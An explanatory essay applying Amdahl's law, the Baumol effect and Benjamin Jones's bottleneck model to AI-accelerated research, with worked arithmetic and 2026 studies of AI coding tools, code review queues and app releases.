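# Amdahl's law, Baumol effects and the limits of partly automated innovation

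## Amdahl's law, the Baumol effect and the stages of innovation

Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect both describe what happens to a whole when only part of it improves. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, implies that if half of a computation's running time can't be shortened, the whole can never run more than twice as fast. The Baumol effect, from economics, is that when some activities become cheap, spending and labour shift to those that stay expensive, which then govern overall cost and growth. Both ideas are now regularly used in arguments about artificial intelligence and innovation. A new medicine, reactor or program passes through a pipeline of stages, from invention through testing, approval and manufacturing to adoption, and AI may well speed up some stages far more than others. The stage that currently limits the whole pipeline is called the binding stage, or bottleneck.

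### The dispute over gradual change

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They follow a technology through invention (a new method), innovation (a product that uses the method), early adoption (individuals learn what to do with the product) and the slower part of diffusion, in which organisations and laws adapt. In a slide deck with the same title, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives a legal example in which diffusion means persuading law firms to adopt an AI research tool widely.

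Each stage has its own speed limit. In a May 2026 post, Kapoor and Narayanan list such limits as the need to build products, change how organisations work and get through regulation. These limits can last for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. The stages in the post describe the spread of AI itself, but the same reasoning applies to a medicine that AI helped to design, which also has to wait for trials, regulators and doctors.

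Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they do not expect capabilities to stall. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. This position is consistent, but it means that only measurements of adoption and output, not benchmark scores, can test the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. Those figures fit the gradual view, but they would also fit a world in which rapid effects had not started yet.

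The opposing camp thinks it is about to start. If AI can do AI research, each model helps to build a better one, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, expects AI systems to take over AI research from end to end, and thinks the future after that is nearly impossible to forecast. Thompson reports that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance of this end-to-end automation by 2028 at 60 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that can build itself as a major development in the history of technology, with large benefits for science and a greater risk that humans lose control. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in such forecasts, but it also sees the evidence sooner than outsiders do.

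Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, this implies that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous round and learned from it. The piece also gives the counterargument that an AI with superhuman coding skill may have picked up general abilities that let it advance in other areas without much feedback. Whether AI needs real-world feedback at every step therefore determines whether slow adoption also slows invention or invention can get far ahead of adoption.

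*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection. It grants that the effects may arrive gradually, but denies that gradual arrival makes a technology continuous with earlier ones. That may be right, but it does not resolve the question of speed. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make one exception to the speed limits, for misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

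### What the optimists concede

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is probably the most useful statement of the optimistic side, because he accepts bottlenecks from the start. He imagines AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what would still hold them up. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, and extra intelligence likewise helps little where something else is scarce.

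Amodei names five such limits. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists cannot choose between theories without more results from accelerators. Third, some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, humans impose constraints through law, habit and government, and Amodei blames these for much of the lost promise of nuclear power and supersonic flight. Fifth, physical laws limit such things as how many transistors fit reliably on a square centimetre of chip.

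Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with most of this so far. Unlike them, Amodei expects intelligence to be constrained by these limits at first but gradually to get around them, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or by improving the clinical trial system. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the same non-intelligence limits will constrain the effect on science. He forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He calls his predictions guesses, and says the key question is how fast the limits weaken and in what order.

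### Amdahl's law

In a 1967 conference paper, Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that running many processors side by side would speed up computers less than other engineers hoped. He estimated that data housekeeping took up about 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed. He thought a special design might halve this, but the remaining housekeeping would still have to run in sequence. Extra processors would therefore increase speed by a factor of five to seven at most, no matter how many were added.

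The general formula takes two lines. Let the original process take one unit of time, and let a share p of it become s times faster:

new time = (1 − p) + p/s

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s], which is always below 1/(1 − p)

The ceiling is the limit as s grows without bound, when the fast part takes no time and only 1 − p remains.

Suppose, for illustration, that a medicine takes 12 years to develop, with 4 years of discovery and preclinical work (laboratory and animal studies), 7 of clinical trials and 1 of regulatory review. Discovery and preclinical work make up a third of the time, so p = 1/3 and the ceiling on the overall speedup is 1.5.

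| Change | Discovery and preclinical (years) | Trials (years) | Review (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Instant discovery | 0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Tenfold faster discovery | 0.4 | 7 | 1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Trials halved, discovery unchanged | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Tenfold faster discovery, trials halved | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

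Halving the length of trials saves three and a half years, almost as much as making discovery ten times faster. The two changes also reinforce each other, because speeding up one stage makes the other a larger share of the time that remains. The three and a half years are 29 percent of a 12-year pipeline, but 42 percent of one that faster discovery has already shortened to 8.4 years.

Writers on AI and science have applied the same calculation to other fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI can address 30 percent of what holds back commercial aviation, which limits the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. For pure mathematics he guesses perhaps 90 percent, and thinks a tenfold speedup is plausible. But tenfold is the maximum, and it requires the 90 percent to take no time; if AI did that part ten times faster, the whole would go 5.3 times faster. In *Why AI will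 not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a biomedical project, so doing them a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5 percent. The arithmetic is sound in each case, but the shares are guesses, and nearly all of the disagreement is about them.

By the same formula, the tenfold speed-up Amodei forecasts is possible only if the stages that stay at their old pace took up at most a tenth of the original time. The illustrative medicine would have to arrive in 1.2 years, but its trials and review alone take 8. The forecast can therefore be right only if the slow stages also shrink a great deal, or if the time a single project takes is the wrong thing to measure, and Amodei argues both.

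### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol came to his problem by studying theatres and orchestras. In *Performing Arts, The Economic Dilemma* (1966), he and William Bowen asked why performing companies were always short of money. A string quartet needs four players for the length of the piece, as it did in Schubert's lifetime, whereas a factory worker produces more each decade. Factory wages rise with output, and musicians' pay has to roughly keep up, or too few people will become musicians. Since the quartet takes as many hours of work as before and each hour costs more, concerts become steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

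Baumol turned this into a model of a whole economy in 1967. Output per worker grows at a steady rate in one sector and stays flat in a second, and wages in both rise with output per worker in the first. Unit cost therefore stays constant in the first sector and rises without limit in the second. If buyers give up the more expensive product, the second sector dwindles. But if they insist on having the two products in constant proportions, a growing share of the workforce has to move to the second sector, and with a constant workforce the economy's growth rate tends to zero.

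A small example shows how close the Baumol effect comes to Amdahl's law. Suppose 100 workers divide equally between two products that people always want in equal amounts, and each worker makes one unit. If productivity in one sector rises tenfold, keeping the amounts equal requires about 91 workers in the unimproved sector and 9 in the other. Output of each product then rises from 50 units to about 91, a factor of 1.8. Amdahl's formula gives the same factor when half the work (p = 0.5) is sped up tenfold (s = 10).

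The two ideas differ once the proportions can change. Amdahl's law gives the time a fixed process will take when each part's share of the time is set in advance. Baumol described how people respond, including by paying more for the slow activity, moving into that line of work or learning to do without it. Economists' weak-link models of research, in which tasks are so complementary that the worst-performed one holds down output, fall between the two. Baumol's account also includes a wage effect that has no counterpart in Amdahl's law. If AI makes workers elsewhere more productive, hospitals that run trials will have to pay their nurses more to keep them, and a trial will cost more even though it proceeds exactly as before.

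### Time, output and cost per success

Amdahl's law in the form above is about latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of projects finished per year. Cost per success is total spending, including spending on failures, divided by the number of projects that work. People on both sides of the debate treat these measures as interchangeable, but a stage can limit one without limiting another.

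Suppose a country's hospitals can run 14 trial programmes at once and each takes seven years, so that two finish per year. If laboratories produced ten times as many candidates, the queue would grow but still only two programmes would finish per year. Doubling the number of trial sites would let four finish per year, though each would still take seven years. If a programme costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $1 billion. If better candidates raised the success rate to one in five, the cost per success would halve and the number of new medicines would double, but patients would wait just as long for any particular one.

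Regulatory review, by contrast, accounts for only a twelfth of the latency in the 12-year example, but it could limit throughput as soon as applications multiplied if the agency had staff for only a handful a year.

A reader commenting on Blekhman's essay argues that when AI proposes candidates faster than laboratories can test them, a smaller fraction gets tested, so what researchers learn depends increasingly on how the candidates are ranked. The reader suggests testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones to check whether the ranking is any good.

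Much of Amodei's case for faster progress in biology rests on increasing the number of discoveries made each year. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, typically a tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He notes that biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. That delay does look like a shortage of insight. He thinks that many, perhaps most, such discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue them in parallel. If so, discoveries per year could rise tenfold even if each resulting medicine still spent seven years in trials. The argument is weakest on turning those discoveries into medicines, because that would also require many more hospitals, patients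 and trial staff.

### Two assumptions in the arithmetic

The ceiling of 1/(1 − p) holds only if the share of slow work is fixed. Amdahl had some grounds for assuming this, because he reported that the housekeeping share of computing had barely changed in ten years. Nobody quoted above gives comparable evidence for science. Duraisamy says the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold, and Amodei hopes that better science will make human trials less necessary, which would also change the proportions.

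The arithmetic also assumes that the stages stay the same, in the same order and without overlapping. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six modules was AI drug design. The company cut the time by building its own facility for animal studies, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. This is evidence for bottlenecks, as Blekhman argues, but it also shows that people can shorten a slow stage once they have a reason to. Blekhman says office computers had a similar history, with gains that took more than a decade to appear and came after firms had reorganised their work. Computer scientists raised a related objection to Amdahl's law itself, known as Gustafson's law, which holds that people with a faster machine tend to take on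 bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner.

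## How much research speeds up when AI does only some of its tasks

In Amdahl's formula, the slow part of a process never gets faster. A research director can speed it up, though, by spending what AI saves on one task on more staff or equipment for the others. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, concludes that this helps a good deal but usually still leaves a limit on how much research can speed up. That limit depends more on how many kinds of task AI can take over than on how well it does them.

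### The model

Jones starts with an outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer. Progress on it requires many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do some. "Machines" here includes centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a person would. It divides a fixed budget among the tasks so that the outcome improves as fast as possible.

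If r is the output of a single task, the pace of progress is proportional to a kind of average over all the tasks:

pace ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) determines which kind of average this is, and so how strong the bottlenecks are. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, in which high output on one task makes up for low output on another. With θ = 0 it is the geometric mean, and with θ = −1 the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the worst task counts. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," Jones said in an April 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026). For example, if half the tasks have an output of 1 and machines raise the output of the other half to infinity, the ordinary and geometric means are infinite, but the harmonic mean is 2.

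Other economists describe the same thing with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The conversion is σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5, and θ = 0 means σ = 1. Tasks are weak links whenever θ is below 0.

Besides θ, the effect of AI depends on the automation share (the fraction of tasks that machines perform) and on how much more machines get done per dollar than people do at those tasks.

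### Better machines, same tasks

Suppose first that machines improve at the tasks they already do and take over no new ones. The effect of a small improvement depends only on the share of research spending that goes on machines, which statistical agencies already measure. Call this share s (not the speed factor in Amdahl's formula). Machines that are 1 percent better raise the pace of progress by s percent. American and OECD statistics put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones usually takes s to be one third. He warns that much of this third pays for buildings and materials, which AI has no obvious way to replace.

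Large improvements yield less than the 1 percent rule suggests, because a laboratory spends a shrinking share of its money on machines as they get cheaper to use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research, in which extra computing power loses value at the margin if human labour does not grow with it. If machines become k times better, Jones's formula is

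gain in pace = [1 − s(1 − k^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and as k grows without limit, the gain approaches (1 − s)^(−1/b).

With θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the exponent −1/b is −2. Machines that are ten times better multiply the pace of research by 1.7, and machines that are a hundred times better multiply it by 2.0. Infinitely good machines would multiply it by (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25, so the first tenfold improvement provides more than half of the maximum possible gain.

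Even 2.25 is too high a limit for AI alone, because it assumes that telescopes, buildings and chemical supplies also become infinitely good. If AI can do half of the machine tasks and the rest stay as they are, AI improves tasks that took up only a sixth of the old budget, and the limit drops to (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44.

### Moving money to the slow tasks

Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.5 when a third of the work takes no time, and Jones's figure of 2.25 is the square of that.

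Suppose a laboratory works on one project at a time and spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on staff. Each project takes 12 months, 4 for the machine tasks and 8 for the human ones. If the machine tasks become instant and free, a project takes 8 months, which is the 1.5-fold speedup given by Amdahl's law. But the laboratory also saves $1 million a year. If it uses that money to hire 50% more staff, the human work takes five and a third months instead of 8, and the overall speedup rises to 2.25-fold.

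The savings let the laboratory raise spending on the remaining tasks by a factor of 1/(1 − s), here 1.5, whatever the value of θ. The direct gain from the machines, before the laboratory moves any money, does depend on θ. When θ = −1, this gain also happens to be a factor of 1.5. When θ is close to minus infinity, there is almost no direct gain because the laboratory still has to wait for its worst task, so almost all of the improvement comes from moving the money.

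This makes a tenfold speed-up somewhat easier than under Amdahl's law. If money moves freely and θ = −1, the unimproved tasks can account for up to 32 percent of the original spending (1/√10), instead of a tenth of the original time.

But this assumes that 50% more staff will do the work 1.5 times as fast, and often they won't. Hiring more nurses won't shorten a drug trial that has to follow its patients for a year. If the 8 months in the example are such a follow-up period, the speed-up is only 1.5. The laboratory could still use the spare million to run 50% more projects at the same time, and would then finish 2.25 times as many a year, each taking 8 months. So Jones's figure may hold for the number of projects finished per year even if it doesn't hold for the time each one takes. This requires enough patients for the additional trials, and projects that don't have to wait for one another's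 results.

Extra research money also achieves less when researchers working in parallel repeat each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Jones's model has no such penalty, and doubling the budget doubles the pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes one as an exponent on total research effort. If the exponent were 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration, the gain of 2.25 would shrink to 1.5.

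The gain may also fade over time. Jones's figures describe the pace of research just after the machines improve, before faster progress has changed the field. He cites evidence that in economic growth, and in Moore's law (the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip), each further percentage gain gets harder as progress accumulates. In such cases, he expects a burst of AI capability to raise the pace more at first than later.

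### Taking over human tasks

Research can speed up much more if AI also takes over work that people do now. If people keep only a fraction ρ (rho) of their present tasks, the limit on the speedup with infinitely good machines is [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b). Jones again uses θ = −1 and s = 1/3. With these values, if AI takes over 25 percent of human tasks, research speeds up by at most a factor of (2/3 × 0.75)^(−2) = 4. If it takes over 90 percent, the limit is (2/3 × 0.1)^(−2) = 225.

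No machine is infinitely good, so the table below also gives results for finite improvements. These use Jones's full formula and his assumption that machines already perform half of all research tasks. "Today's quality" means that machines have the same average cost advantage over people on the new tasks as on the old ones.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Machines of today's quality | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
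|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Improving machines without automating more tasks soon stops speeding up research, as the top row shows. Automation alone also has a limited effect. If machines of today's quality took over every human task, the pace would rise only 2.25 times, and if they were no cheaper than people for the same output, it would not rise at all. The largest increases require both much better machines and much more automation.

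Jones then asks what a tenfold acceleration would require. He treats tenfold as the mark of a transformative AI because the Industrial Revolution raised the growth rate roughly 10 to 20 times. With θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks (53 percent, by the formula) before a tenfold acceleration became possible. At 60 percent, the machines would need to be about a hundred times better than today's, and at 80 percent about ten times better. Jones applies this to Amodei's picture of millions of AI geniuses in a data centre. If more than half of the human tasks in a field have to happen away from a computer, no number of geniuses will make it progress ten times faster. Jones thinks speedups of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible, and these would still make an enormous difference over the long run.

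For any field that depends on instruments, a threshold of one half is probably too low. Like the 2.25 figure, it is based on the assumption that every machine becomes infinitely good, and Jones notes that large multiples are harder to reach if AI performs only some of the machine tasks. Suppose half of today's machine spending, a sixth of the whole budget, goes on things AI cannot improve. By the same formula, AI that takes over 90 percent of human tasks would then multiply the pace by at most 18, rather than 225. A tenfold gain would require AI to take over 78 percent of human tasks, and taking over all of them would multiply the pace by at most 36.

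Jones therefore expects results to vary widely across fields. He says a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, but that the gains may be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. Slow fields also hold back fast ones in the wider economy, which he calls a double bottleneck.

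Someone who expects AI to remove bottlenecks can accept nearly all of this. Jones takes the share of tasks left to people as given, but that share may fall every year. In the *Efficiency vs Capability* model, each improvement in the technology also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. With θ = −1, every 1 percent fall in that share raises Jones's ceiling by about 2 percent. The disagreement is then about how far and how soon the human share will fall.

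### How strong the bottlenecks are

Most of the results above use θ = −1, and they change a lot with other values. In the next table, s is still one third, and machines of every kind are again assumed to be infinitely good.

| θ | σ | Largest gain if AI takes over no new tasks | Share of human tasks AI must take over for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ | 0 | 1.5 | 85% |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 68% |
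| −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 53% |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.4 | 30% |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 7.6 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | none |

Jones suggests judging θ by how much damage a single mistake does. A rocket with a thousand good parts and no engine will not fly, and a failure at any critical step can likewise ruin a research project. Where this is true, θ cannot be above 0. This rules out none of the rows in the table.

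The most direct estimate comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They used a production function like the one above, with the members of a team as the inputs. They gave each researcher or inventor a score based on citations, then tested which kind of average of the members' scores best predicted the impact of the team's papers and patents, separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Their estimates of θ appeared to be negative in every field and were about −1 in the median field, which means a team's results were closer to what one would expect of its weaker members than of its stars.

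Jones acknowledges that this study varied people, not machines, but says the same analytic principles apply. They may, though the estimate measures how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, not how well doing more of one task makes up for doing too little of another. People also choose their teams, so a star may write a paper with a much weaker partner because the project is minor. In that case, the partner did not cause the paper's low citation count.

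The data also cover too small a range to show what happens when one input becomes a million times more plentiful, even though researchers differ widely in how often they are cited. And a team writing a single paper has little chance to redesign the work around its best member, whereas a field with cheap AI would have years to find methods that use more thinking and fewer experiments, which would bring θ closer to 0. The study is good evidence that weak links are common in research, but much weaker evidence that the right value of θ for AI is −1 rather than, say, −0.25. The table shows how much the results depend on that value.

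*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) instead assumes σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, in which there is no ceiling. In that model, research effort is cognitive labour to the power 0.7, multiplied by physical labour and capital to the power 0.3. The 0.7 comes from American data on labour's share of research spending. The paper acknowledges that cognitive labour and human labour differ. A more basic problem is that the spending data determine the exponent but don't show whether σ is 1.

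The choice of σ hardly matters for moderate improvements. Suppose cognitive work takes 70 percent of the budget and becomes ten times cheaper. If we ignore duplicated effort, the pace of research rises by a factor of 5 with θ = 0 and 3.7 with θ = −1. If cognitive work becomes a thousand times cheaper, the factors are 126 and 9.6. So even a well-measured small acceleration in the next few years would do little to settle which model is right about extreme capabilities.

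Jones also argues from history. If bottlenecks were weak, he reasons, tools that vastly improved some research tasks should have made progress explode, and they did not. Inverting the matrix for one regression (a statistical estimate of how several factors relate to an outcome) on a large data set would take him a lifetime by hand, but it takes his computer a minute. Telescopes and microscopes, which are central to astronomy and biology, improve on the human eye by similarly vast amounts. He also mentions AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins but leaves most of the steps in drug design undone.

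The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows how fast economics progresses. Jones acknowledges this in his talk, and says only that there does not seem to have been a radical break when statistical software arrived. The argument also depends on the task's share of research. Cutting a calculation from a working lifetime to a minute makes it about 5 million times faster. If θ were 0 and such calculations made up 5 percent of research, research as a whole would go 2.2 times faster, and economists could easily have missed that over several decades, especially if their problems were also getting harder. If the calculations made up 30 percent, research would go about 100 times faster, which economists would surely have noticed. So the argument counts against θ = 0 only if the task was already a large part of research before computers took it over, and few economists spent much of their time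 inverting large matrices by hand.

Progress may also have failed to explode because new tools created new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, points to particle physics, where computers radically improved key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. If new work kept the automation share down, the historical record is evidence that this share is hard to raise, and θ remains as uncertain as before.

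Estimates for AI research are no more settled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) found that computing power and researchers substitute for each other easily (σ = 2.58) under one set of assumptions and hardly at all (σ about 0) under another. The data consisted of only 27 yearly observations from four companies.

### Measuring the three quantities in one field

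Jones proposes that AI benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, could supply better numbers. A researcher would first list the tasks that a research outcome requires, then count how many correct results a dollar buys from AI and from people on each task. The tasks on which AI produces more correct results per dollar make up its automation share, and the size of its advantage on them gives its productivity.

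His example is PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers. PaperBench divided the work into 8,316 separately gradable tasks and measured how well people and AI did and how long they took. The best AI system in that study could replicate 21 percent of the tasks. Estimating θ would take an additional experiment, in which researchers varied the quality or amount of work on some tasks and recorded the effect on the final result. If much better coding hardly increased the number of successful replications, θ would be low.

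Such a benchmark would also need a different scoring method. Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, an ordinary average, which suits an exam. But in research, the 2 percent that AI gets wrong may ruin the whole project, so when θ is low, the score should depend mainly on the tasks AI does worst. People can catch the mistakes, but checking then becomes a human task that limits the pace of research. Jones therefore thinks AI that can reliably check its own work might matter a lot, since it could take on more tasks with less human verification.

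Another problem with counting tasks is that the count depends on how the work is divided. If a benchmark's designers split data analysis into ten tasks instead of one, AI's share may go up although nothing in the laboratory has changed. Weighting tasks by spending is probably better, since the limits in Jones's formulas depend on what fraction of the old budget went on tasks that AI still can't do. For drug development, that means including the cost of laboratory work, animals and patients, none of which are part of a machine-learning benchmark.

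## Software development after coding became fast

Software is the first pipeline in which AI has made one stage much faster and researchers can count the output of several others. A team decides what a program should do (specification), writes the code, reviews it, tests it and releases it, and then people may or may not use it. Review usually happens through a pull request, in which a programmer proposes changes and colleagues read them, ask for revisions and either merge them into the shared program or reject them. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, records the dates of most of these steps. Specification and testing leave fewer records, and neither of the two large studies from 2026 measures them directly.

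### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each merged per month by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent in code projects created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones. Most firms would probably gain less, because this company put no limit on the use of AI coding tools and had a lot of new code.

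The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI did not cause all of this increase; He et al. estimate that it multiplied output by 1.46. They compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that changed output across the whole company.

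The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so productive programmers may have used more AI because they were shipping more code. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average adoption effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

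Reviewers had to deal with the additional code:

| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, whole company (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

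By these figures, human reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21/39), mostly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. If the company had still required human comments on 39 percent of pull requests, its output could have grown to only about 1.7 times its earlier level. It avoided this limit by relying on AI reviewers and on human approvals without comment.

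The queue data fit this account. Before the surge, 90 percent of the merged pull requests that received a written human comment went from first edit to merge within about 63 hours. This figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, but only because more of them skipped careful review. AI reviewers hardly add to the wait, since the median time before one starts work is one to five minutes (*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026).

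The effect of the lighter review on quality is less clear. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9 to 15 percent. The share that undid earlier changes did not rise. After merging AI-written code, developers were busier overall, but their bug fixing did not increase disproportionately. A sudden collapse in quality is therefore unlikely, but these measures would miss defects that take months to surface, or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

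Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported somewhat worse figures in 2025. It found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98 percent more pull requests, while review time rose 91 percent and bug counts 9 percent, according to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026). Faros has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such problems, but its finding on review time is consistent with the queues at He's company.

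### From lines of code to downloads

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses public GitHub records and Microsoft's data on tool use to study more than 100,000 developers. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when AI tools were less common, and compares how their output changed. The table shows the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a numbered version for users.

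| | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) | Autonomous agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

The study's headline result, that AI raised coding activity by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, comes from summing the commits row and the releases row separately. The release total has no entry for autonomous agents, which cannot issue releases themselves. Interactive agents alone give a cleaner comparison, with 109 percent more commits and 20 percent more releases. The 20 percent figure depends heavily on one tool, Claude Code, whose adopters issued 29 percent more releases. The estimates for the other two products were close to zero, with wide margins of error.

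People may also adopt a tool just as they are about to get busy, which would make any tool look effective. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23 percent. So this bias can't explain most of a 109 percent rise. It is a bigger concern for an estimate as small as 20 percent, though the researchers report that the non-AI tools had much smaller effects than AI at every stage.

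They then looked at software released to the public. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and Google's app store recovered modestly from a long decline. But each month's new releases attracted no more total use in their first three months than earlier groups had, measured by downloads for Google and Chrome and by ratings for Apple. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

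Demirer and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the new apps did not even match people's tastes better, because so few found an audience. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but a 50 percent rise in the monthly number of new apps was enough to offset that fall, and by April 2026 the number had at least doubled. The number of new apps with a modest audience therefore probably rose. If users moved to them from other apps, total use would stay flat even though some people were better off.

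### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The model fits the autocomplete results best with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25, a tighter bottleneck than the 0.5 Jones usually assumes. If human effort at the later stages is held fixed, their formula implies that even infinite code would raise releases by only 9 percent. Interactive agents raised releases by about twice that, so in this model they must also have helped with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. This supports Jones's argument that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does one of them.

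The figure of 0.25 is fragile, however, because it comes from fitting two parameters to five data points and depends a good deal on the large drop between lines of code and files. AI tends to write long-winded code, so some of the additional lines may not reflect additional work. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion, but users can still accept wordy code.

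Counts of projects and releases can also hide a gain. A developer who makes twice as many improvements to the same three projects still counts as working on three projects. Releases vary in size too. With 109 percent more commits and 20 percent more releases, the average release contains about 1.7 times as many commits. If the extra commits are useful, the release count understates what users are getting.

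Review is the best-supported bottleneck at He's company, where comments per reviewer barely changed while pull requests tripled. Review explains less of what happened on GitHub, because Demirer and colleagues don't observe it separately from testing or the decision to release, and any of these could account for the drop between pull requests and releases. He's company also shows that a firm can ease the review bottleneck quickly if it accepts less human checking. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's view that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working designed before AI. If so, firms can redesign at least some of those ways of working.

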